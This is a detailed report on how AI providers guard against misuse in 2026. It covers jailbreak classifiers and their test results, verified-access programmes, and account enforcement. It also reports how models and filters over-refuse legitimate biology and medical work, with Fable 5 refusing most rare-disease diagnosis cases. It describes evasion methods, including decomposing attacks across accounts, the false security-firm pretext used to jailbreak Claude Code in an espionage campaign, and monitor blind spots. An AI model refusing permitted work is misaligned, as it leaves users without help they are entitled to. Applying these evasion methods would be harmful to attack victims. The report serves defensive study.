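final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and classifier work better together than either does alone because they make different mistakes. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The same reasoning supports using several imperfect safeguards in layers, which Bengio and colleagues call *defence-in-depth*. Layering works less well when one trick defeats several layers at once.

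Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks in each version. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company counted an attack as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Share of real traffic refused |
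|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. None found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

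The savings in computation are large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk attacks, so finding only one could partly be luck. The tests also differed in the models protected, the questions asked and the payments offered. Anthropic's later version of the older design cut refusals from the original 0.38% to 0.073%, so most of the fall in refusals does not come from the new architecture.

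According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the payment programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's published result for the final version comes from the payment programme, so it doesn't show how that version would fare against similar experts. It does suggest that an attacker without such skill or tools would have great difficulty finding a universal jailbreak.

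### Tasks split into harmless-looking requests

The decomposition attacks that Wybitul describes are harder to catch when the attacker spreads the requests across several accounts, because a classifier that checks one conversation at a time gets only part of the plan.

Brown and colleagues built an attack of this kind and tested it on cybersecurity exercises. A standard monitor caught almost every attack that stayed within one conversation, even when the attacker had divided it into steps. When the researchers spread the steps across separate accounts, the monitor caught only 20% of the attacks.

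A fairly weak open-weight model planned these attacks. It solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them by giving pieces to a stronger model, GPT-5.2, which never received a whole task. This weakens the argument that refusals will at least stop people who lack the skill to divide up a task, because a model that anyone can download may be able to divide it for them.

To catch such attacks, Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that compares conversations across accounts. It works in four steps:

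1. A standard monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It groups the conversation with similar ones from other users.
4. If the request looks suspicious enough, or the group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to block the request.

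Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of the traffic had almost no extra delay. In a simulation with 100 innocent conversations for every malicious one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks while blocking 1.5% of innocent conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% while blocking the same share of innocent conversations. To catch 85%, the new monitor had to block 4.3% of innocent conversations and the standard one 9.0%. The new monitor also stopped attacks earlier. It caught many ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers tended to reuse variations of the same trick from different accounts.

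These results are promising, but a large provider that used such a monitor this way would block too many innocent people. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the researchers found that the monitor's advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows. A provider could instead use the monitor to select cases for review rather than block them immediately. The provider would also need to keep and compare records from many users, which is difficult when it has agreed not to retain some customers' data.

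Timing is another difficulty. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. Some transcripts contained harmful tasks that a user had split into steps within one conversation. The researchers marked the period from the agent's first harmful commitment until it carried out the overall goal, and checked whether each monitor first raised the alarm during that period.

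Each monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the split tasks, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96%. But the second monitor raised its first alarm at the right time in only 17% of cases. The best-timed monitor, which first extracted the relevant passages and then judged them, did so in about 50%.

Most of the badly timed alarms came too early. Early alarms may be acceptable if the provider only wants to stop the attack, since an alarm is useless once the agent has sent stolen data. But a reviewer may find only preparatory steps an innocent user could also have taken. With most of the models that Pramod and colleagues used as monitors, the better-performing designs also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. A provider that counted these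 alarms against the user would be treating a refused request as a completed one. The researchers used a single model to write the agents' replies and simulate their tools, so the results may not apply to real attackers.

### Over-refusal in biology and medicine

An average refusal rate of 0.05% can hide much higher rates for people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. The prompts in each set shared a type of task but had different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. The models' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The company behind a model was a strong predictor of its refusals. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's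 models gave the same general safety reason, which suggests that the company's filters were responsible more often than the models' own reasoning.

A high refusal rate did not mean that a model was good at telling the prompts apart. The researchers measured this ability with a statistic called *Youden's J*:

J = share of highest-risk prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the highest-risk prompts. But even the highest-risk prompts described legitimate research, so a model can score well by refusing every scientist who works on dangerous organisms.

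Low refusal rates can reflect poor judgement. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for help making something more harmful. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused only about 1% of the time.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents refused 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a danger hidden in the data. One legitimate task asked for proteins that would bind to a snake toxin, as an antivenom must. One invented task asked for help producing an unnamed protein that only the attached file identified as a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hidden hazards. Most combinations refused the legitimate tasks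 more often than the hazardous ones.

The design of the test partly explains this result. The legitimate tasks were full of alarming vocabulary, while the researchers wrote the dangerous ones to avoid it. But a careful attacker would also avoid such vocabulary. Providers' filters accounted for most of the refusals and usually acted before the model had examined the data. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model refused another 4%.

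Having the model assess a task before doing it might help. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was dangerous instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. The models still missed most of the hazards, and the filters left only a small sample.

Filters can also block medical questions that have little to do with weapons. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of a set of medical licensing exam questions and 20% of questions about published biomedical research. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none. More than 90% of the refused exam questions came from the part of the exam that covers basic science. The refusals hid how capable Fable 5 was, since it correctly answered 96.6%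 of the exam questions it did not refuse.

The most extreme result came from a test that asked the model to suggest rare diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The researchers suspected that their prompt, which described the model as a clinical decision support system, might be responsible, but Fable 5 still refused 91% of those cases when they used a plainer prompt. Anthropic's documentation described a fallback to Opus 4.8 for flagged requests. The researchers saw no sign of this fallback in any of the 1,945 refusals they recorded across all their tests, so a user in the same position would have received no answer.

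## Checking who gets access

A provider can spare some legitimate users these refusals by checking who they are and loosening their restrictions. The most developed programmes of 2026 are in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that even a request to find vulnerabilities in code can serve defence or attack. By August, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

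### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations could use more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

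OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme by September. OpenAI can therefore run such checks on a large scale. But these figures don't measure how well the checks keep attackers out, because they don't include how many malicious people applied or how many got in.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI set out the following arrangement in late November 2026.

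| Level of access | Who can apply | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | The general models with their usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, for defensive work such as analysing malicious software |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses only, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest general models as well, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber, for work such as simulated attacks |
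| Red with separate approval | Selected Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI needs separate models for the Red tier because refusal training is part of the model itself and cannot be switched off for one customer the way a filter can. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under standard access and 2.0% under Blue access, which lifts the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

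Blue access makes more difference to less extreme requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request to write a working exploit for a published vulnerability, which a defender might use to check that a fix works. Standard GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and supplied a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do that. The prompt named the website but contained no evidence that the user had permission to attack it, so at that level of access OpenAI was relying on its checks of the customer.

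Those checks have become stricter as the models have improved. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber's hacking ability as High and GPT-6 Cyber's as Critical, the top level of its risk framework. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI released the model in November to a small group of Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks.

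### What each step proves

An applicant begins by describing the security work they want to do and the account they will use. Anyone can write a plausible description, so it proves little on its own, but the provider can compare it with later behaviour. If a company says it will review its own code and then spends a week probing someone else's server, the provider has a reason to ask questions.

Before the next step, the identity check, OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a hardware security key (a small physical device used to sign in). It also disables sign-in by password, so a criminal who has stolen a defender's password cannot use the account. But the owner can still lend someone the key, and malicious software on the owner's computer may be able to use a session that is already open. Verifying who opened the account also does not show what that person intends to do with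 it.

For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check by the verification company Persona, followed by OpenAI's review of the customer's eligibility. Such a check can establish that a business exists and that the applicant represents it. The type of business is also some evidence of why the customer wants access, since a company that tests banks' defences has an obvious reason to ask for exploits. It is weaker evidence of what any particular employee intends, and a dishonest security professional is more dangerous than most impostors because they have both the access and the skill to use it.

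OpenAI approves the organisation but does not verify each employee's purpose. The organisation's administrators decide which staff and projects may use the looser settings. These are off until an administrator turns them on, and staff using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, through a ChatGPT account must also switch them on before making a request. This limits accidental use and lets a company keep the permissive models away from most of its staff, but OpenAI depends on the administrators to choose well and to revoke access when people leave.

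Assigning applicants to a tier takes more judgement. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This last criterion favours a company that protects thousands of customers over a researcher who protects one small project. That may be a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it measures usefulness as much as trustworthiness, so an entirely honest applicant could fail to qualify.

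Approved customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers. OpenAI can see a request to attack a server, but it usually cannot see a contract between the tester and the server's owner. It asks developers who build agents for this work to check each proposed action against the approved scope, hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and keep records. These precautions help honest companies prevent their agents' mistakes, but a dishonest company can leave them out.

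Approval also becomes less reliable with time because people change jobs, companies change owners and criminals take over accounts. OpenAI's enterprise guide does not schedule regular rechecks of a customer's eligibility, although changes to the programme have partly served that purpose. Individuals who already had access had to add a hardware key by 1 October 2026 to keep it, and a Red customer that wants GPT-6 Cyber must get further approval. Otherwise, OpenAI depends on monitoring. Customers whose access it suspends can appeal if they need it back before a seven-day period ends.

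### When the provider cannot see the traffic

Monitoring is difficult when a customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, which banks, hospitals and law firms may want in order to protect confidential records. In April 2026 OpenAI warned that these customers might face limits on its more permissive models. It gave the same warning about customers who use the models through another company's platform, because OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose of the request.

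OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system for catching attacks spread over many requests or accounts. The customer keeps the records on its own servers, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across the records and send OpenAI a warning that gives the type and severity of the problem but not the text of the records.

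OpenAI previewed this system in August and by November generally required zero-retention customers to use it with GPT-6 Cyber. The design reduces the number of people who can read confidential work, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. When deciding whether to suspend a customer, OpenAI's staff can't read what the customer wrote unless the customer shares it. An honest company has a good reason to share, but a malicious one can refuse, and OpenAI must then act on the warning alone or let the activity continue.

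Anthropic initially took the opposite course. It told applicants that an earlier version of its cybersecurity programme required data retention, although a customer could set up a separate workspace for the programme and keep zero retention elsewhere. In August 2026 it announced that it would keep data for 30 days on its most capable models. It expected customers to dislike the rule but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic soon softened the plan, saying that companies with zero-retention policies would be able to keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

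The two companies now hold fairly similar positions. Both accept that a provider needs some record of past requests to catch a patient attacker, and both are trying to leave that record with the customer.

### The programmes at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works much like OpenAI's. It began with one tier of access and now has three, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. According to Anthropic, organisations that use its developer console or Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while organisations on smaller plans, independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply only for the Defense Access tier.

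Applicants give details for verification, describe their work and, as Anthropic explains, attest to the security controls that their tier requires. An attestation is a formal statement by the customer, which makes a false claim easier to punish but is weaker evidence than an inspection. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the customer must assign the programme to particular workspaces after approval, so one approval does not loosen the model's restrictions for the whole company.

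Some work stays blocked even for approved customers. Anthropic (2026) told one approved organisation by email that its safeguards would still block ransomware development, and that the programme was the wrong route for such requests. The email also explained how to report a mistaken block of work that the approval covered. This combination makes sense if verification is good but imperfect. Verification gives customers access to activities with a large legitimate use, while model restrictions still block those that hardly any defender needs.

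Google controlled access to the whole model. On 30 September 2026, it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Shao found that by November, Google's Fairwind Program was offering vetted defenders the model without its cybersecurity restrictions.

Withholding a whole model protects against dangerous uses that the developer has not thought of, because outsiders cannot use the model at all. But it also deprives legitimate users of much more. Someone who wants the model for medicine or mathematics loses it because of what someone else might do with its hacking ability. OpenAI's tiers avoid some of that loss by giving the public the general model and withholding the specialised one, provided that the safeguards on the general model work.

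### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Unauthorised people can get access to a model even when its developer approves only a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release, and gave it to about 40 organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed source, a handful of unauthorised people in a private online forum had access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

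*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises how the group reportedly gained access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, and guessed where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. The group reportedly kept using the model but did not use it for attacks.

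If the reports are right, the outsiders got in through a supplier, without having to deceive anyone who was vetting customers. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the 40 or so organisations, and that a leak was therefore "bound to happen". Lindner also thought that China must already have the model, but he was guessing from how easily the outsiders had got in, and the reports of the incident contain no direct evidence for it.

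OpenAI's later rules for GPT-6 Cyber address part of this weakness. By default, requests from a customer's software must come from a listed network address, so knowing where the model is would not be enough to gain access. An insider on an approved network would still get through.

### Fraudulent and resold accounts

Ordinary accounts are easier to obtain than places in a restricted programme, and some attackers need many of them. Chinese laboratories relied on such accounts to copy Claude, a case Rescorla cites as an example of hidden misuse. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Some access came through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

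Identity checks are probably most useful against this kind of operation. Someone who needs thousands of accounts would have to find thousands of people willing to present a passport, or thousands of convincing forgeries. The checks would be a much smaller obstacle to someone who wants a few dangerous answers and needs only one account. A provider that judges its identity checks by how many fake accounts they prevent could therefore see good results against copying and miss how poorly the checks stop a lone attacker.

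Resale of access is also a problem because the person using the model is no longer the person who passed the check. OpenAI therefore prohibits it, but allows a supervised alternative. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which approved security companies, such as Accenture and CrowdStrike, use the models on behalf of their clients. The clients get the findings and repairs, but only the security company has access to the model. OpenAI then has far fewer organisations to check, and relies on the security companies to confirm that their clients own the systems they want tested.

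### Customers that terms of use cannot bind

A provider can enforce its terms of use, including the ban on resale, against a company that has signed a contract, has assets and wants to keep its account. It can do little against someone who signed up under a false name in a country where it cannot sue. If it closes that person's account, they only have to open another.

Very powerful customers can also be hard to hold to the terms because they can retaliate. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to allow the use of its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

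Anthropic had no doubt about the department's identity and knew roughly what the department wanted to do. They disagreed about who should set the limits. The government argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a lawful product, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic argued that the technology was not reliable enough for some of these uses and that the law had not caught up with others. A provider can usually end a dispute with an ordinary customer by closing the account, but the department could seriously harm Anthropic for insisting on its terms.

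### Objections to access programmes

Wybitul's privacy concern, that verification ties people's real names to their most sensitive questions, applies to all of these programmes. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that Private Safety Processing, which addresses this concern, is only for eligible business and developer accounts and leaves the settings of consumer plans unchanged. An independent researcher who gets Blue access through a personal ChatGPT plan therefore has to prove their identity but doesn't get the same protection for their work.

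Small teams may also be left out. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), the software developer Andrew O'Shei accepts that restricting GPT-6 Cyber is a practical way to give defenders a head start. But large companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. If those maintainers cannot use the best tools, attackers with similar models may find the flaws in their code first, exposing everyone who depends on it.

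OpenAI has tried to meet this objection by committing $1 billion in September 2026 to subsidised access, training and support. It gave priority to groups with limited security resources, including water companies, community banks, local governments and open-source maintainers. A maintainer may also benefit when a larger company uses GPT-6 Cyber to find flaws in the maintainer's code and reports them. OpenAI has itself reported flaws that an earlier model found in open-source software.

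The subsidy lowers the price but does not remove the restrictions on who can apply. Individuals cannot normally apply for Red access, and Blue access does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. A maintainer who works alone can get help from somewhat older models but generally cannot get it from the strongest ones, even with a verified identity and a long public record of good work. OpenAI has reason to exclude individuals, since one person is unlikely to have the network controls it requires of companies. A maintainer without an employer could still qualify if a foundation or university provided those controls and applied on the maintainer's behalf.

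Defenders in poorer countries face more obstacles. An American bank can easily afford a paid plan and a hardware key, but a hospital in a poorer country may not. OpenAI began its subsidy in the United States and said it planned to extend the subsidy to partner countries within weeks. That leaves unclear whether other countries will receive it, though attackers can reach their hospitals just as easily.

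Checking who gets access also raises the question of whether AI companies should choose who may defend themselves. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, it gave them months to find flaws with a tool that others could not use. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI said it would rely on clear, objective criteria and automate access decisions over time.

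OpenAI has handled access checks better at the lowest tier of its programme than at the highest. Individuals applying for Blue access follow a published checklist, although completing it does not guarantee approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI selects the first customers itself. Some selection is hard to avoid when a company releases a dangerous model gradually. The objection to this selection would be much weaker if providers published their reasons for refusing applicants and let an independent body hear appeals.

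### Microsoft's proposal for wider checks

Governments could also take the decision out of companies' hands by setting the rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls on them to expand know-your-customer checks in proportion to the risk. Providers would identify who is obtaining very large amounts of computing power or special access to high-risk capabilities. They would also find out who ultimately controls that access, and watch for signs that someone has stolen it, evaded the checks or seriously misused it.

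Who ultimately controls a customer matters because a company with clean paperwork may be acting for someone else. Asking for the name on the account would not reveal this, but tracing the company's owners might, as it sometimes does in banking, where the same trick is common.

Microsoft also wants countries to agree on minimum standards for when a provider must investigate a customer more closely, which records it must keep, and how companies can share information while protecting it. Without common standards, someone rejected by one provider can apply to another, and a careful provider may lose business to a careless one. Common standards would reduce both problems, but a person wrongly marked as dangerous could lose access everywhere at once. Any such system would need a way for people to see and correct what companies share about them.

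Checks on computing power could reach some people whom an access programme cannot, including those who rent machines to train or run an open-weight model. But Microsoft's proposal concerns computing at the scale the most advanced models need. Running a downloaded model for one person takes far less computing power, so a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers would also miss many people who use open-weight models to avoid an identity check.

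## Watching accounts and acting against users

Providers check the identity of only some users, and a customer who passes can still misuse the model later. Account enforcement covers everyone with an account because it depends on what the account does over time. It can reveal misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation, but it often begins only after some of the damage is done.

### From an automated flag to the police

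In April 2026 OpenAI described how it deals with users who may be planning violence. Software first searches conversations for signs of a violation. OpenAI says its tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and *hash-matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. People cannot read the conversations of hundreds of millions of users, so a reviewer will probably never see a case that the software misses.

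A flag is more informative when the provider considers it alongside the account's other activity. Someone who asks when a politician's office closes may want to visit. The question is more worrying if the same user has spent a week describing their anger at the politician and asking about weapons.

A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer study. OpenAI uses people at this stage because software can detect signs of danger without identifying the user's intent. For example, a crime novelist and someone planning a murder might trigger the same classifier.

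Minor violations may lead to a warning or a limit on use. If OpenAI finds an offence that justifies a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. This is difficult because a banned user can sign up with a new email address and connect through a different network. Users can appeal against any of these decisions.

OpenAI does not report most bans to third parties. When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, it investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. It notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. When a user is in distress, it may instead alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. In April, it was also planning to let adults name a trusted person for it to contact.

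### When another company stands between provider and user

This procedure is harder to follow when the user's account is with another company. If a company builds a homework app on OpenAI's models, for example, the students sign up with that company, and OpenAI receives all their questions from one customer.

Safety identifiers let OpenAI tell one student from another. The app's maker can create these codes by running each student's email address or user number through a *hash function*, which always produces the same code for the same student.

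OpenAI recommends the codes but does not require them. The app's maker has a good reason to use them, because without them one student's repeated questions about toxins could make every student lose access to the service. The codes don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so if the maker adds a live voice feature, it must attach the same codes there too.

Even a carefully run system has gaps. A student whose code OpenAI has blocked may be able to sign up for another company's app and appear under a new code. In an emergency, OpenAI may need the app's maker to identify the student before the police can act, and a small software company may have nobody trained to do this. OpenAI also cannot lift a block, so the app's maker would have to give a wrongly blocked student a new code, and a real offender could get back in the same way.

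### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

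Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent two to six hours getting into a database, copying it and sorting the contents, and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

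The attackers deceived the model with a false story, but their accounts' behaviour was still visible. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. An authorised, automated security test might also produce heavy traffic, so the volume alone would not have proved an attack, but it did give investigators a reason to look at what the accounts were doing.

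By then the group had stolen passwords, system settings and sensitive data. Anthropic found evidence that the group had also passed on its access to some victims' systems to other teams. Banning an attacker from Claude does not close a hidden account on a victim's server. The victim has to do that, so Anthropic's warnings to the affected organisations were at least as important as the bans. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them and coordinating with the authorities. It did not say when the campaign started, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group worked undetected.

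Anthropic also used the investigation to strengthen its model restrictions, expanding its detection of new attack patterns and improving its cybersecurity classifiers. It later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to update its classifiers and probes again. Account enforcement can therefore help protect people from later attackers even when it comes too late for the first victims.

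The method continued to spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, worked in similar ways. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components.

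In another case, criminals stole a company's *API keys*, the secret codes that its software used to sign in to an AI service. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would have found a genuine customer, and a ban would have punished the victim of the theft. In a case like this, the provider should cancel the key and warn the customer.

### The Russian and Iranian influence operations

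On 8 October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced bans on two groups of accounts that had spread political propaganda through a fake research centre and invented journalists. One group appeared to be in Russia and the other in Iran. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but that group used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Both groups had reached real audiences before OpenAI banned them.

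The Russian group mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the group ran a body called the Social Research Center and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These recruits produced much of the centre's published research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

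The operators also claimed to have written to schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority. The messages told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR found a Peruvian report that one such event had taken place (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

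OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. It gave this one a 5, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their own reports are poor evidence of their influence.

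The Iranian group used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors under seven false names. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The earliest article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month of the announcement. The group may not have used ChatGPT from the start, but it had about 15 months to build a record of published work. The bans did not remove that work. When NPR reported the case, posts under one of the false names were still in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site.

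A stricter model would probably have done little to stop either group. Journalists also ask for help improving an article or writing to an editor, and the Russian group mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for its superiors, which a filter would have had little reason to flag. In most cases, OpenAI did not see this group using its models to create campaign material. But the progress reports gave investigators valuable evidence, since they described work done outside ChatGPT, including the running of the research centre. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI to save themselves work and that this "helped get them caught".

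Bans can still have a limited effect on a determined group. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 and banned again a year later. The group had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some groups use several AI models. Providers therefore have good reason to share their findings, so that when one closes an account, the others know what to look for.

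### Tumbler Ridge

In the espionage and propaganda cases, the provider found the misuse late. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI found the user about eight months before the attack and decided not to tell the police.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported that the shooter killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

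O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's part in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI closed the account for a violation but did not refer the case because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral at the time.

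The shooter also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for finding people who came back after a ban, but did not find this account until after the police had released the shooter's name. OpenAI then gave the account to the police. The letter does not describe how the shooter used the account, so outsiders cannot judge whether finding it earlier would have revealed a clearer threat.

OpenAI had been changing its referral rule for several months before the letter. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* described the earlier rule, which let a reviewer report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. The new criteria are more flexible and do not require a user to spell out a plan. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account it had closed in June 2025 if it discovered that account under the new criteria.

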